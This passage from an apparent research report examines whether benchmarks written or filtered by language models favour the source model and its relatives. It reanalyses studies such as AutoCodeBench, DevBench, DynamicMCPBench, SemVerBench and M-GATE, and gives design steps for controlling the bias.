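Standard contamination checks are unlikely to detect this advantage. For *Nemotron 3.5 Super and Lightning* (2026), NVIDIA compared the two models' later-stage training data with 30 benchmarks and removed 20,671 samples, about 0.09 percent of the data, that matched 1,808 benchmark questions. A judge model classed copies, paraphrases, leaked answers and leaked methods as contamination, but classed overlap in style as benign. This rule is sensible for removing leaks, but it leaves any stylistic advantage in place. Thankaraj and colleagues detected benchmaxxing better, though still imperfectly, when they compared how training samples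 would change the model than when they compared the samples' meaning.

Real leaks of test questions can also raise the scores of related models together. *Benchleaking Is Accelerating* (2026) tested four public base models on 20 benchmarks by giving them a few test questions and letting them continue. Some models wrote out further questions from the same test, with options and answers. A leak in a base model can pass to every model built on it, so the whole family may score well on a test for reasons unrelated to who wrote it.

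The paper proposes an "Anti-Hack score", which counts every leaked question as wrong. A model that answered 80 of 100 questions correctly, including 15 that had leaked, would score 65. The adjustment doesn't correct for an advantage from style, because that advantage doesn't depend on leaked questions.

### A coding test built with DeepSeek models

Two code benchmarks offer more direct evidence about the source model's relatives. Chou, Liu and colleagues (2025) used only DeepSeek models to produce *AutoCodeBench*, a set of 3,920 programming problems in 20 languages. They expected any bias to favour DeepSeek's models and hoped to keep it from affecting comparisons between other model families.

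In the pipeline, DeepSeek-V3 first turns a piece of real code into a working solution and writes inputs to test it. A program runs the solution on those inputs to get the correct outputs, and then DeepSeek-V3 writes the problem. Running the code prevents DeepSeek-V3 from miscalculating an output, but the problem it writes can still leave out something the tests require. A model that makes the same assumptions as DeepSeek-V3 might fill that gap correctly.

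Two more DeepSeek models filter the problems. DeepSeek-Coder-V2-Lite attempts each one ten times, and the pipeline drops those it solves every time. DeepSeek-R1 then removes problems whose tests do not match their descriptions. Chou and colleagues hoped that the first filter would put DeepSeek models at a disadvantage and offset any advantage they gained from the other steps.

They followed five models through these stages on a sample of 3,600 problems in six languages. The figures are percentages of problems solved on the first attempt.

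| Evaluated model | Before filtering | After dropping easy problems | After the critic | Total change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 51.4 | 31.6 | 38.7 | −12.7 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 48.9 | 28.7 | 36.2 | −12.7 |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 47.1 | 25.7 | 31.6 | −15.5 |
| o3 | 46.4 | 28.1 | 34.9 | −11.5 |
| Qwen2.5-Coder-32B | 39.9 | 17.1 | 22.0 | −17.9 |

The two DeepSeek models lost 14.1 points on average, and the other three lost 14.0. DeepSeek-V3, which wrote the problems, dropped from third place to fourth when the easy problems were removed.

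Chou and colleagues note that this filter hurt the smaller Qwen model most. Much of the difference arises because easy problems make up more of a weak model's score. Based on the figures, the filter removed at least 29 percent of the problems. If it removed 30 percent, Qwen had solved 93 percent of those, DeepSeek-V3 97 percent, and o3 89 percent. Qwen lost more points than DeepSeek-V3 even though it had solved fewer of the removed problems.

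They also observe that the critic helped reasoning models more, with DeepSeek-R1 gaining 7.5 points, Gemini 7.1 and o3 6.8. This too is mostly because dropping problems that nobody can solve multiplies every score by the same factor, so high scorers gain more points. A factor of 1.25 predicts all five final scores to within a point. For DeepSeek-R1, which was the critic, it predicts 35.9. The actual score was 36.2, so its filtering barely favoured it.

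Chou and colleagues conclude that their process may favour DeepSeek models but that the effect is minimal. The evidence supports this for the filters, but it cannot show whether writing the problems helped DeepSeek models, because even the first column of scores comes from problems DeepSeek-V3 had already written. Measuring that effect would require a version of the benchmark written by another model.

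Even a small advantage could matter because some models' scores are close. On the full benchmark, among models answering without extended reasoning, DeepSeek-V3 scored 48.1, GPT-4.1 48.0 and Kimi K2 47.8. If writing the benchmark gave DeepSeek-V3 half a point, that would account for its lead over both. Six professional annotators judged 87.6 percent of the problems they checked to be valid. In the remaining problems, about one in eight, the tests and the description may disagree, and assumptions shared with the source model could help.

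Chou and colleagues point out that the same workflow can produce training data. If a developer trained models on that data, they would have been trained on problems very like those in the benchmark, as in the experiments by Thankaraj and colleagues.

### Newer relatives of three source models

*DevBench*, the code-completion benchmark by Kumarappan and colleagues, provides the comparison that *AutoCodeBench* lacks, with tasks written by three source models (GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and DeepSeek-V3) from identical instructions. The instructions drew on a billion records of developers using code-completion tools, which left the models little freedom to choose familiar topics. Automatic checks and human reviewers kept between 87.3 and 88.0 percent of each model's 684 candidate tasks, so the selection did not favour any one model.

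Of the nine evaluated models, three came from OpenAI, two from Anthropic and one from DeepSeek, while the other three had no relative among the writers. Kumarappan and colleagues fitted a logistic regression, which estimates how each factor changes the odds of passing a task:

log-odds of passing = model + writer's family + language + task type + length + *b* × (same family)

The last term equals *b* when the evaluated model and the writer share a developer, and zero otherwise. Because the regression also controls for each model's ability and the difficulty of each writer's items, *b* measures the interaction that defines source-model bias. Kumarappan and colleagues found no significant effect, but they report neither the value of *b* nor its confidence interval.

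That omission makes the result harder to use. A rough calculation from the number of tasks and models puts the margin of error at about 2 percentage points, or more if relatives tend to fail the same tasks. The study would probably have detected an advantage of 5 points but could easily have missed one of 1 or 2.

Even so, an advantage of that size would rarely change the ranking, because each family wrote only a third of the tasks. A family that gained 2 points on its own third would gain about 0.7 overall. That gain could reverse the order of Claude Sonnet 4.6, at 32.6 percent, and the unrelated Mistral Medium 3.5, at 32.1 percent, but not the order of most other pairs.

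The choice of relatives may also have reduced the effect. GPT-4o and GPT-5.5 are nearly two years apart and may have been trained quite differently. In the experiment by Alemohammad and colleagues, a single change of recipe made text from a model by the same developer less useful. A benchmark that ranks the source model's close contemporaries, such as a smaller model distilled from it, could show more bias than *DevBench* did.

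Other comparisons have not found a consistent family advantage either. In *SHELF*, the differences went in both directions. Zheng and colleagues found that most families scored slightly higher on computer-science questions written by their own members, but the Claude and Qwen3 families scored lower.

### Judges that favour their relatives' answers

Family effects are clearer in grading. *Who Judges Matters* (2026) had judges from the Llama, Qwen, Gemma and Yi families compare answers from all four. Each judge's support for the four families adds up to 2, so the average per family is 0.5.

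| Family that wrote the answers | Support from its own judge | Average support from the other three | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama | 0.542 | 0.509 | +0.033 |
| Qwen | 0.620 | 0.544 | +0.076 |
| Gemma | 0.543 | 0.459 | +0.084 |
| Yi | 0.497 | 0.421 | +0.076 |

Each of the four judges supported its own family more than the other judges did, by 0.067 on average. Part of that difference arises because the other judges favour their own families, which lowers the support they give to the rest. A judge raised its own family's support by about 0.05 relative to the neutral value of 0.5.

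Comparing how different judges rate the same family's answers controls for the quality of those answers. Qwen's answers were the strongest overall, but Gemma's judge showed the largest preference for its own family. In a regression, the odds that a judge supported an answer were 31 percent higher when both came from the same family, and this effect remained stable after controlling for the answers' quality, length and similarity. If familiar style caused the preference, controlling for similarity should have reduced it, unless the similarity measure missed the relevant features of style.

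Distillation could create the same problem between model families. If a developer trains a small model on GPT's answers and a benchmark uses a GPT model as its judge, the judge may score the small model's answers higher because they resemble its own. Researchers call this preference leakage. It is a grading bias, but like any advantage for the source model's relatives, it depends on which models were trained on another model's text.

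*Play Favorites* (2025) offers a way to separate a model's favour towards itself from its favour towards relatives. It estimates the two with separate terms in a regression of judges' scores, then checks whether the results survive other assumptions, such as a different type of regression or an adjustment for the length of the answers. The same idea would work for benchmark authorship:

score = model's ability + item's difficulty + *a* (if the model wrote the item) + *b* (if a relative wrote it)

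*DevBench* did not evaluate its writers, so it can estimate only *b*. A study that evaluated both the writers and their relatives could also estimate *a*. If *b* were close to *a*, excluding the source model from the ranking would achieve little, because its relatives would keep nearly the same advantage.

### When unrelated models have learned from the source model

All these comparisons need models with no link to the source model, and such models are becoming harder to find. Chou and colleagues say that bias becomes harder to measure as models from different families learn from one another through distillation. Kumarappan and colleagues warn that code models share much of their training data, so using several models as writers cannot remove every common pattern.

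Suppose a test written by a source model adds 4 points to the scores of that model's relatives and 3 points to the score of a competitor trained on its outputs. Comparing the relatives with the competitor would show an advantage of only 1 point, because the competitor shares most of the benefit. A model with no connection to the source model would be 4 points behind the relatives and 3 behind the competitor.

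A benchmark may therefore show no family effect because relatives gain nothing, or because nearly every evaluated model gains about the same amount. Either way, the ranking of those models is mostly sound. But if they all gain, their scores overstate how well they would do on human-written text, and a new model that has learned little from other models' writing is at a disadvantage. A human-written version of the test could reveal this shared gain, if it were equally difficult and had not leaked into any model's training data.

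## Benchmarks written by several models at once

A designer can dilute the source model's advantage by dividing the writing among several model families, instead of leaving the source model out of the ranking. Four benchmark studies from 2026 took this approach and tested whether models scored higher on items from their own family. All four reported little or no systematic bias, although some individual models scored more than 25 points higher on their own family's items.

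### A zero average with large gaps

Kamiński, Galyukshev and colleagues (2026), in *DynamicMCPBench*, tested how well models use outside tools such as databases and stock-price services. The tools run on servers that follow the Model Context Protocol (MCP), a standard way of connecting models to software. The pipeline produces each task in three steps:

1. A model reads the descriptions of the available tools and invents a realistic user request.
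2. An explorer model tries to fulfil the request with the live tools.
3. If the explorer succeeds, a distiller model from another family turns the recorded run into a task. It lists checkpoints, which are the tool calls and values that a correct solution must produce.

Twenty-four models attempted 750 of these tasks three times each, and a model was credited with a task only if all three of its attempts passed. For 17 of the models, a member of the same family had written some of the tasks. The table shows the percentage of tasks solved by each of the eight models that the researchers accessed through commercial services.

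| Evaluated model | Other families' tasks | Own family's tasks | Own-author gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 mini | 24.0 | 52.2 | +28.2 |
| GLM-5.1 | 46.4 | 71.9 | +25.5 |
| Kimi K2.6 | 39.3 | 48.2 | +8.9 |
| Grok 4.3 | 31.4 | 33.3 | +1.9 |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 46.3 | 46.7 | +0.4 |
| Qwen3.7-Max | 52.0 | 45.1 | −7.0 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 41.8 | 23.3 | −18.5 |
| MiniMax-M3 | 43.0 | 24.0 | −19.0 |

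The average gap across all 17 models was +0.5 points, and the median was −0.2. Kamiński and colleagues concluded that there was no systematic self-preference but flagged GLM-5.1 and GPT-5.4 mini as exceptions.

The large positive gaps are better established than the negative ones that offset them. The printed scores imply that GLM models wrote about 114 of the tasks and GPT models about 46, but Claude only about 30 and MiniMax about 25. GLM-5.1's gap is 5.5 times its standard error, and GPT-5.4 mini's is 3.7 times. The two large negative gaps are only a little over twice their standard errors, and chance alone would produce about one gap of that size among 17 models.

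The average also gives more weight to families with more models. Six of the 17 models are Qwen models, which all took the same Qwen-written tasks. Averaging within each of the ten families first raises the overall average to +2.0 points, with a standard error of roughly 2. The data are therefore compatible with no average advantage, but also with one of 5 points.

A ranking can be unfair even if models gain exactly zero on average from answering their own items, because it depends on how much each model gains compared with its competitors. Suppose two equally able models each wrote 15 percent of a benchmark. If one gains 25 points on its own items and the other loses 25, their average gain is zero, but their overall scores differ by 7.5 points.

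GLM-5.1's overall score shows how a gap on some of the tasks feeds into the total:

(114 × 71.9 + 636 × 46.4) / 750 = 50.3

Kamiński and colleagues rescored each model without the tasks its own family wrote. Only three pairs of neighbouring models swapped places, and the new ranking had a correlation of 0.997 with the old one. GLM-5.1 dropped from second place to third, with a score of 46.4. GPT-5.4 mini has a larger gap between own-family and other tasks, but it lost only 1.7 points because its family wrote fewer tasks, and it stayed in eleventh place.

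### Favoured authors or easy tasks

GLM-5.1's gap could mean that its family's tasks favour GLM models, or that those tasks are easy for everyone. The right correction depends on which is true. If the tasks are easy for everyone, the original 50.3 was fair and the corrected 46.4 is too low, because the correction excludes 114 easy tasks that still count towards competitors' scores. A safer comparison of GLM-5.1 with DeepSeek-V4-Pro would score both on the tasks neither family wrote.

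Kamiński and colleagues do not report how other models did on GLM's tasks, but they released the result of every attempt, so anyone can calculate it.

Some parts of the pipeline could give authoring models an advantage. One is task selection. A task enters the benchmark only if the explorer completed it, so the explorer's family has already solved every included task that it explored.

The benchmark also replays the recorded results of the explorer's tool calls, to give every model the same conditions. A call that the explorer never made returns an error, so a model that tends to choose the same tools as the explorer has an advantage. Only one tool is acceptable at 84.5 percent of the checkpoints that require a tool call. Human reviewers of one Qwen model's results would have passed half of the runs that the automatic scorer failed. Many of those runs may have reached the goal by a route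 the recording did not cover.

Neither feature explains why Claude Haiku 4.5 and MiniMax-M3 did worse on their own families' tasks, but the result would make sense if those tasks were harder. The gap also doesn't fully reflect how mixed the authorship is, since the explorer and the distiller always come from different families.

Averaging over families can remove the effect of difficulty. Suppose family *i* has ability *a*ᵢ, its items are easier than average by *e*ᵢ points, and it gains *h*ᵢ points on its own items. Its own-author gap is then

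gapᵢ = *h*ᵢ + *e*ᵢ − (average *e* of the other families)

Ability cancels out of each family's gap, but the gap still depends on how easy the items are. When all the families' gaps are added together, each *e* is added once and then subtracted in equal shares across the other families' gaps, so item ease cancels too. The average gap therefore equals the average authorship advantage, provided that every family has equal weight. A single family's gap still includes differences in item ease, so a large one is a reason to investigate but not yet a measure of bias.

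### What a small null result can rule out

*SemVerBench* (Chen and Liu, 2026) tests whether models understand the rules for software versions. A program often accepts only certain versions of another package. For example, the constraint ">=2.0, <3" accepts version 2.5 but not 3.1. In each of the 240 items, the model must decide whether a given version satisfies a given constraint under the rules of one of three package systems.

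Sixty items came from the systems' official tests. Claude, GPT and Gemini models each proposed another 60 in response to the same request for difficult cases. Chen and Liu discarded the models' proposed answers and had two independently written programs calculate each answer, keeping an item only when the programs agreed. This prevented a model from benefiting from its own wrong answers, but it could still gain by proposing cases that it handled well.

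The table shows the percentage of correct answers on the model-written items.

| Evaluated model | Own family's items | Other families' items | Own-author gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 90.0 | 86.9 | +3.1 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 84.4 | 81.7 | +2.7 |
| GPT-5.1 | 79.4 | 74.7 | +4.7 |
| GPT-4.1 | 84.4 | 74.4 | +10.0 |
| GPT-4o | 80.6 | 72.2 | +8.4 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 70.0 | 83.9 | −13.9 |

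None of the positive gaps was statistically significant. But each one compares 60 items with 120, and at an accuracy of 80 percent the standard error of the difference is

√(0.8 × 0.2 / 60 + 0.8 × 0.2 / 120) = 0.063,

or about 6 points. A gap has to reach about 12 points to be significant at the 5 percent level. For the study to have an 80 percent chance of detecting an advantage, the true advantage would have to be about 18 points. Most of the effects described so far in this report are much smaller, so the study would usually have missed them.

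Chen and Liu ran each model three times, but this adds little precision because the models gave nearly the same answers each time and repeated runs do not add new items.

The only significant gap was Gemini's, with a *p*-value of 0.02. If the tests of the six models were independent, at least one would produce a *p*-value this low about 11 percent of the time even with no real effect. The Bonferroni correction, which divides the usual 5 percent threshold by the number of tests, would require a *p*-value below 0.008. Gemini's *p*-value is above that threshold, so the result is weak evidence that models do worse on their own items.

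A difference in item difficulty is a simpler explanation that fits the whole table. Suppose Gemini's items were 12 points harder for every model and no model had an advantage on its own items. Gemini would have a gap of −12, and Claude and GPT would each have a gap of +6, because Gemini wrote half of the items in their comparison sets. The actual family averages follow a similar pattern, at −13.9 for Gemini, +2.9 for Claude and +7.7 for GPT.

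Weighting the three families equally removes the effect of difficulty and gives an average gap of −1.1 points, which shows no sign of favouritism. However, the standard error of this gap could be almost 4 points, so an average advantage of 5 or 6 points remains possible.

The official tests may be a poor neutral comparison, even though none of the evaluated models wrote them. All six models scored between 92.8 and 99.4 percent on those items, and Chen and Liu warn that the models may have memorised them from public code.

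### Adjusting for harder questions

For *BenchBench*, Zheng and colleagues had eight model families write English computer-science questions and twelve models answer them. They caution that negative gaps, like those of Qwen3 and Claude, can arise because a family writes harder questions, but they published enough detail to allow a rough adjustment for difficulty.

Their difficulty figures support that caution. The twelve models answered 84.6 percent of Qwen3's questions correctly and 85.7 percent of Claude's, the two lowest figures, compared with 90.7 percent of Gemini's. The next table subtracts each family's advantage in ease from its own-author gap. Its figures are in percentage points and rounded separately.

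| Family | Own-author gap | Ease of its questions compared with the others' | Remaining gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT | +2.6 | +1.5 | +1.1 |
| Gemini | +1.8 | +2.7 | −1.0 |
| Doubao | +1.5 | +1.3 | +0.2 |
| Llama | +1.0 | +2.2 | −1.2 |
| DeepSeek | +0.7 | −0.1 | +0.8 |
| Grok | +0.2 | −0.3 | +0.5 |
| Qwen3 | −3.1 | −4.2 | +1.1 |
| Claude | −9.1 | −3.0 | −6.1 |

The adjustment turns Qwen3's apparent disadvantage into a small advantage and brings seven of the eight families within about a point of zero. It is approximate because the ease figures include the author's own answers and cover only questions that software could grade.

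Claude's remaining gap of −6.1 points is harder to explain. It comes from one model's answers to 243 questions and is a little over twice its standard error. With eight families, the chance that at least one gap would be that far from zero by luck is roughly one in five.

### Mixing authorship with ability

*From Static Benchmarks to Dynamic Protocol* (Yoa, Yoon and colleagues, 2026) measures family bias using ATAD, a benchmark that consists mostly of short passages in which a model has to find something out of place, such as a sentence that contradicts the others or suddenly changes tone. GPT-4o, Gemini 2.0 Flash, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Llama 3.3 70B each produced 700 problems, and twelve models attempted all four sets.

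For each author's family, they calculated

bias index = average accuracy of the family's models on its test − average accuracy of all other models on that test

They reported −0.53 for GPT, −0.24 for Gemini, +2.00 for Claude and −0.57 for Llama, and concluded that no family had an advantage on its own test.

Both averages in this formula come from the same test, so its difficulty cancels, but they come from different models, so differences in ability remain. A family of strong models would have a positive index even with no authorship advantage, and a family of weak ones could have a negative index despite having an advantage. The own-author gap has the opposite problem, since it removes the effect of ability but keeps the effect of difficulty.

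The study's accuracy tables show how much the models' ability can affect the index. Applying the formula to all twelve models gives +13.9 for GPT, −4.8 for Gemini, −9.1 for Claude and +4.3 for Llama. These values differ greatly from the published ones, so Yoa and colleagues must have used a different selection of models or a different weighting. The three weak models Gemini 1.5 Flash, Claude 3.5 Haiku and Llama 3.1 8B averaged between 20 and 39 percent. Leaving them out changes GPT's index from +13.9 to −0.6, although none of them is a GPT model.

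Averaging the index over the families cancels out differences in ability if every family wrote a test and counts equally in the comparison. The four authors on their own meet that condition, but the full group does not, because it has four GPT models and only two Llama models. The table shows how far each author's score on its own test was above or below the average of the other three authors.

| Author | First version of the problems | Final version |
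|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | +1.8 | 0.0 |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | −0.9 | −0.9 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | +1.5 | +0.2 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | +3.9 | −1.2 |
| Average | +1.6 | −0.5 |

The averages separate authorship from ability, which each individual row still mixes. They suggest an authorship advantage of 1.6 points on the first version of the problems and none on the final version. The difference is probably due to what happened between the two versions.

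### Filters that penalise the models they use

In ATAD, the model that writes a problem also tries to solve it, and keeps writing harder versions until it fails. The version it fails to solve enters the benchmark. The benchmark therefore contains many problems that the model that wrote them has already got wrong, which should lower that model's score compared with the other models' scores.

The penalty is limited because the procedure stops after a set number of rounds and keeps the last valid problem, even if its author solved it. Answers also vary between attempts, and GPT-4o still solved 72 percent of its own final problems. The authors' average advantage fell by 2.1 points, which is less than twice the likely standard error, so chance could also have produced the fall.

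A model can therefore have an own-author gap near zero because the penalty from filtering items offsets the advantage from writing them. The two don't necessarily cancel for every model. In the table above, Llama went from 3.9 points ahead of the other authors to 1.2 behind them, while Gemini's position hardly changed.

In another experiment, Yoa and colleagues gave each role to a different model. Claude 4 Sonnet wrote the problems, GPT-4o checked them, and Gemini 2.0 Flash's failures determined which problems were kept. Seven models took this test, and the table compares their scores with their averages on the four original tests.

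| Evaluated model | Original tests | Test with divided roles | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.0 Flash (solver) | 58.93 | 54.57 | −4.36 |
| GPT-4o (checker) | 55.96 | 57.57 | +1.61 |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash-Lite | 57.36 | 56.43 | −0.93 |
| GPT-4o mini | 55.00 | 53.86 | −1.14 |
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 54.18 | 51.71 | −2.47 |
| Claude 3 Haiku | 53.54 | 52.57 | −0.97 |
| Claude 3.5 Haiku | 19.50 | 19.57 | +0.07 |

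Yoa and colleagues concluded that the change of roles broadly preserved the ranking. But Gemini 2.0 Flash, the solver, lost more points than any other model and fell from first place to third. GPT-4o, which had approved the problems, rose from third to first. The five models with no role in making the test lost 1.1 points on average. These results are consistent with a penalty for the solver and perhaps an advantage for the checker, though they come from a single test. Flash-Lite, a model closely related to the solver, did not show this penalty.

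Dataset builders used this kind of filter before language models wrote benchmarks. For Adversarial NLI, a 2020 test of whether one sentence follows from another, people worked against a model over three rounds to collect examples that were difficult for it. The 2021 study of adversarially constructed tests found that such filters can also penalise models related to the one used for filtering.

### Human-written sentences chosen to fool five models

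*M-GATE* (Burkert, Peljak-Łapińska and Zelený, 2026) measures the filter's effect more clearly, because people wrote all the items. Its grammar test has 100 sentences in each of 30 languages, half of them with an error, and a model has to say whether each sentence contains one. For example, one Finnish practice sentence uses *Thaimaaseen* for "to Thailand" instead of the correct *Thaimaahan*.

Professional linguists wrote the sentences and tried each one on five models: Gemini 3 Flash, GPT-4o, Llama 4 Maverick, Grok 4.1 Fast and DeepSeek V3.1. A sentence qualified only if at least two of the five answered wrong. Two other linguists then checked the qualifying sentences, and about 83 percent passed. From these, the team chose mainly the ones that the most models had answered wrong.

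The score is the Matthews correlation coefficient, which is 1 for perfect answers and 0 for a model that always gives the same answer. The best result was 0.36, which on this test is what a model would score if it were right about 68 percent of the time on both kinds of sentence. GPT-5.4 scored −0.16, worse than random guessing. A filter that collects misleading sentences can produce a negative score, because a model that relies on the same cues as the five filtering models will often be wrong.

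To find out whether the filter penalised particular model families, Burkert and colleagues removed one family's influence at a time. For Meta, they kept only the sentences that had fooled at least two of the four models from other developers, which would have qualified whatever Llama 4 Maverick had answered. They then recalculated every model's score. Because the remaining sentences are easier for every model, they compared the average gain of Meta's models with that of all the others.

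| Family | Model used in the filter | Sentences kept, of 3,000 | Gain relative to other families | 95 percent interval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Meta | Llama 4 Maverick | 2,196 | +0.113 | 0.094 to 0.133 |
| DeepSeek | DeepSeek V3.1 | 2,198 | +0.069 | 0.058 to 0.079 |
| xAI | Grok 4.1 Fast | 2,299 | +0.068 | 0.060 to 0.077 |
| Google | Gemini 3 Flash | 2,405 | +0.022 | 0.013 to 0.032 |
| OpenAI | GPT-4o | 2,298 | −0.014 | −0.021 to −0.006 |

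A positive figure means the filter lowered the family's scores. Meta's models gained 0.113, which corresponds to roughly 5 or 6 percentage points of accuracy. That is a large effect on a test where the best model scores 0.36.

The penalty also affected other models from the same developers. Without Llama 4 Maverick, Meta's gain was still 0.116, and without DeepSeek V3.1, DeepSeek's was 0.058. Grok 4.1 Fast is not in the public ranking, so xAI's whole effect comes from Grok 4.20 and Grok 4.3, which did not help choose the sentences.

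OpenAI's models showed no such penalty. GPT-4o is much older than the GPT-5 models in the ranking, which may no longer make the same mistakes. The effect on Google's models was small, even though the linguists had to include some sentences that fooled Gemini 3 Flash. So a shared developer does not determine the size of the penalty, and it did not reliably predict an authorship advantage in *DevBench* either.

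The check probably underestimates the penalty. The team counted all five models' mistakes when it chose the hardest sentences, so sentences that Llama 4 Maverick got wrong were still more likely to be in Meta's reduced set. Burkert and colleagues acknowledge that they did not repeat the selection from the full pool of candidates.

They also tested five leading models or configurations on 541 valid sentences that they had not chosen for the benchmark. GPT-5.4 scored 0.68 on these sentences and −0.16 on the main test, while Gemini 3.1 Pro scored 0.94 and 0.36. The models can evidently find ordinary grammatical errors, and their low scores on the main test come largely from the choice of difficult sentences.

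Each of the 541 sentences had fooled at most one of the five filtering models, so the set was filtered towards sentences those models found easy, although Burkert and colleagues describe it as free of adversarial selection. This may favour those models' families. Claude Fable 5, whose developer had no model in the filter, tied with Gemini 3.1 Pro on the main test but scored 0.05 lower on the easier sentences. A gap in this direction would be expected if the two filters affected Gemini in opposite ways, but it is small enough to have other causes. A random sample of all the valid sentences would give a fairer estimate of each model's grammatical ability.

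## How to design a benchmark that controls for its source model

Most studies so far have looked for source-model bias in a finished benchmark. Many could not measure it well because they had too few items or no unrelated model for comparison. A builder who plans for the bias can avoid both problems. The steps below are in order, from choosing the source model to publishing the results.

### Choose the source model

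The simplest precaution is to leave the source model out of the ranking. This removes that model's advantage, but related models may still have some advantage. Majurski and Matuszek (2025), in *Grounding Generative Evaluations of Language Models in Unsupervised Document Corpora*, had gpt-oss-120b write new questions for six subjects of MMLU-Pro. The thirteen models they ranked did not include gpt-oss-120b but did include three others from its developer, OpenAI.

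The judge needs to be chosen as carefully as the model that writes the benchmark. Kumarappan and colleagues used models older than any they ranked to write theirs, and their judge, Gemini 2.5 Flash, came from a family with no model in the ranking. They also compared the judge's ratings with people's on 450 code completions. The correlation was 0.81, but the ratings differed widely on 50 of the completions.

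A builder who wants to rank the source model too can limit the model's role in writing the benchmark. *SOMA* (2026), a benchmark about body movement in video, ranks Gemini 2.5 Flash, which also wrote its questions. Gemini only filled in fixed templates, which left little room for its own phrasing. Rules took the right and wrong answers from annotations of the videos, which kept Gemini's mistakes out of the answer key.

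Gemini was also one of four models that tried to answer without seeing the video, and the team dropped questions that Gemini and at least one other model got right. The paper describes this as a second safeguard. But the filter removes questions that these four models can guess and leaves in questions that other models can guess, so it could unfairly lower Gemini's rank. It would be better to filter with models that the benchmark doesn't rank.

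The source model also affects the quality of the benchmark, and the strongest model does not always write the best questions. Majurski and Matuszek compared how models ranked on multiple-choice questions written by each source model with how they ranked on human-written ones. The correlation was 0.92 when Llama 4 Maverick wrote the questions, 0.89 for the much smaller Llama 3.1 8B, 0.80 for GPT-4.1 and 0.25 for Llama 3.2 3B. GPT-4.1 mini's questions revealed so much detail that nearly every model scored close to 100 percent.

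*YourBench* (2025), a tool that turns a user's documents into tests, shows another trade-off, between validity and variety. People judged 96 percent of o3-mini's questions valid, the highest share, but its questions were the least varied. DeepSeek-V3 did well on both, with 90 percent of its questions judged valid and the second-highest variety. A small pilot with several candidate source models would reveal such differences.

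### Secure the answer key

*Silencer* found that wrong labels caused most of the bias it measured, so getting the answer key right deserves the most effort. Where possible, computing the answers with a program keeps models' mistakes out of the key.

*PhantomWiki* (Gong, Stankevičiūtė and colleagues, 2025) generates its benchmark without a language model. Its program generates fictional people with relatives, friends, jobs and hobbies, then uses templates to write a short article about each. It builds questions from grammar rules, such as one asking for the nephew of a friend of whoever likes birdwatching. The same rules translate each question into Prolog, a programming language for logical deduction, which finds every correct answer.

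Generating a world of 100,000 people takes under six minutes on eight processor cores, so each evaluation can use a new one. The questions were still hard for models of the time. GPT-4o reached an F1 score of 51 out of 100 on a world of only 50 people, even with all the articles in its prompt.

This prevents all four ways that writing a benchmark can affect a model's own score, but it limits what the benchmark can test. Template sentences about fictional families can test multi-step deduction and search, but not medical judgement or good writing. Some models may also do better than others on stilted prose, though not because they wrote it.

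Gong and colleagues tried having Llama 3.3 70B write the articles, but found factual errors and went back to templates. A benchmark builder who wants natural prose therefore has to check that the model hasn't changed the facts, and can use re-rendering to measure any advantage from the new wording. If a model also proposes the cases, as in *SemVerBench*, the selection can still be biased towards cases that it handles well.

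### Base the questions on human documents

No program can compute the answers in many subjects. The next best basis for the answer key is a document written by people, because the source model can look up the answers in it instead of relying on memory.

In *YourBench*, several models write questions about a passage and quote the words that support each answer. A program compares the quotations with the passage and drops any question whose average match is below a threshold, usually 85 percent. This catches invented quotations but not genuine ones that fail to support the answer. Annotators checked about 2,000 questions, with three annotators per question, and found about 85 percent valid.

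To test the method, the team rebuilt seven subjects of MMLU, a widely used knowledge test, from a few Wikipedia pages each. This cost less than $15 in total. Eight models ranked in the same order on the new test as on the original by average score across all subjects. But all eight were Qwen or Llama models, and they differed widely in ability, so the result is weak evidence about whether the new questions would favour one developer over another.

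The scores for individual subjects matched much less closely, with a rank correlation of 0.30 across the 56 combinations of model and subject. Every model scored at least 24 points lower on the new social science questions, while seven of the eight scored higher on the new virology questions. The new test was therefore better at ranking models overall than at identifying their weak subjects.

Majurski and Matuszek tested grounding on twelve sets of human-written questions. When they pooled questions from five models, the rank correlation with the human-written questions was 0.91 for multiple choice but only 0.61 for open-ended questions. A typical run with GPT-4.1, their most expensive model, cost about $16 for writing the questions and testing models on them.

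As with the translation benchmarks, a high correlation could hide a large shift for one model. With a correlation of 0.91 among thirteen models, one of them could still rise five places. The five models that wrote the questions were also evaluated, but the study did not compare their scores on their own questions with their scores on questions written by other models.

In the MMLU-Pro experiment, which used textbooks, the rank correlation was 0.83. Majurski and Matuszek checked 120 of those questions and found that 111 had correct answers, but the textbook fully supported only 104. According to one book, stainless steel forms a protective oxide layer, but gpt-oss-120b's answer called it chromium oxide. The reviewers marked this wrong because it changed the book's statement. A source model's own knowledge can still enter the answer key, and the model also determines which facts the questions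 cover and how they are worded.

Bommarito used *SHELF* to test whether rankings from model-written tests carry over to human material. Bommarito set the criterion for success when the classification results were already available, but before running the other three kinds of task. For at least three of the four kinds, the rankings had to reach a rank correlation of 0.6 with those from both human collections, with confidence intervals above zero. All four met the criterion, with correlations from 0.77 to 0.95.

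This is good evidence that rankings can carry over, but it does not show that grounding removes source-model bias. Models wrote SHELF's documents from library categories, not from human texts, and none of the ranked embedding models wrote any of them. Bommarito also warns that using several writers neither measures nor removes search systems' bias toward machine-written text.

### Use a third author to separate bias from ability

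A builder who wants to measure the bias needs several authors, with every evaluated model answering every author's items. In the example at the start of the report, model A led B by 84 to 76 on A's test and trailed by 70 to 72 on B's. Let *d* be A's true lead, and let *h*_A and *h*_B be the points that each model gains on its own test. Then

*d* + *h*_A = 8

*d* − *h*_B = −2

The two tests in that example determine only the sum of the advantages, 10 points, and not A's true lead. Writing more items would measure the 8 and the −2 more precisely but would still leave A's true lead unknown.

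A test by a third author, C, supplies the missing equation if it favours neither A nor B, because A's lead on that test is then the true lead, *d*. Suppose A scores 81 on C's test and B scores 76. Then *d* is 5 points, so A's advantage is 8 − 5 = 3 points and B's is 5 + 2 = 7.

The answer depends on C being neutral. If C is related to A and its test gives A 2 extra points, the true lead is only 3, and both advantages are 5. In general, if C's test favours A over B, *d* and *h*_B are too high and *h*_A is too low, each by the size of that bias.

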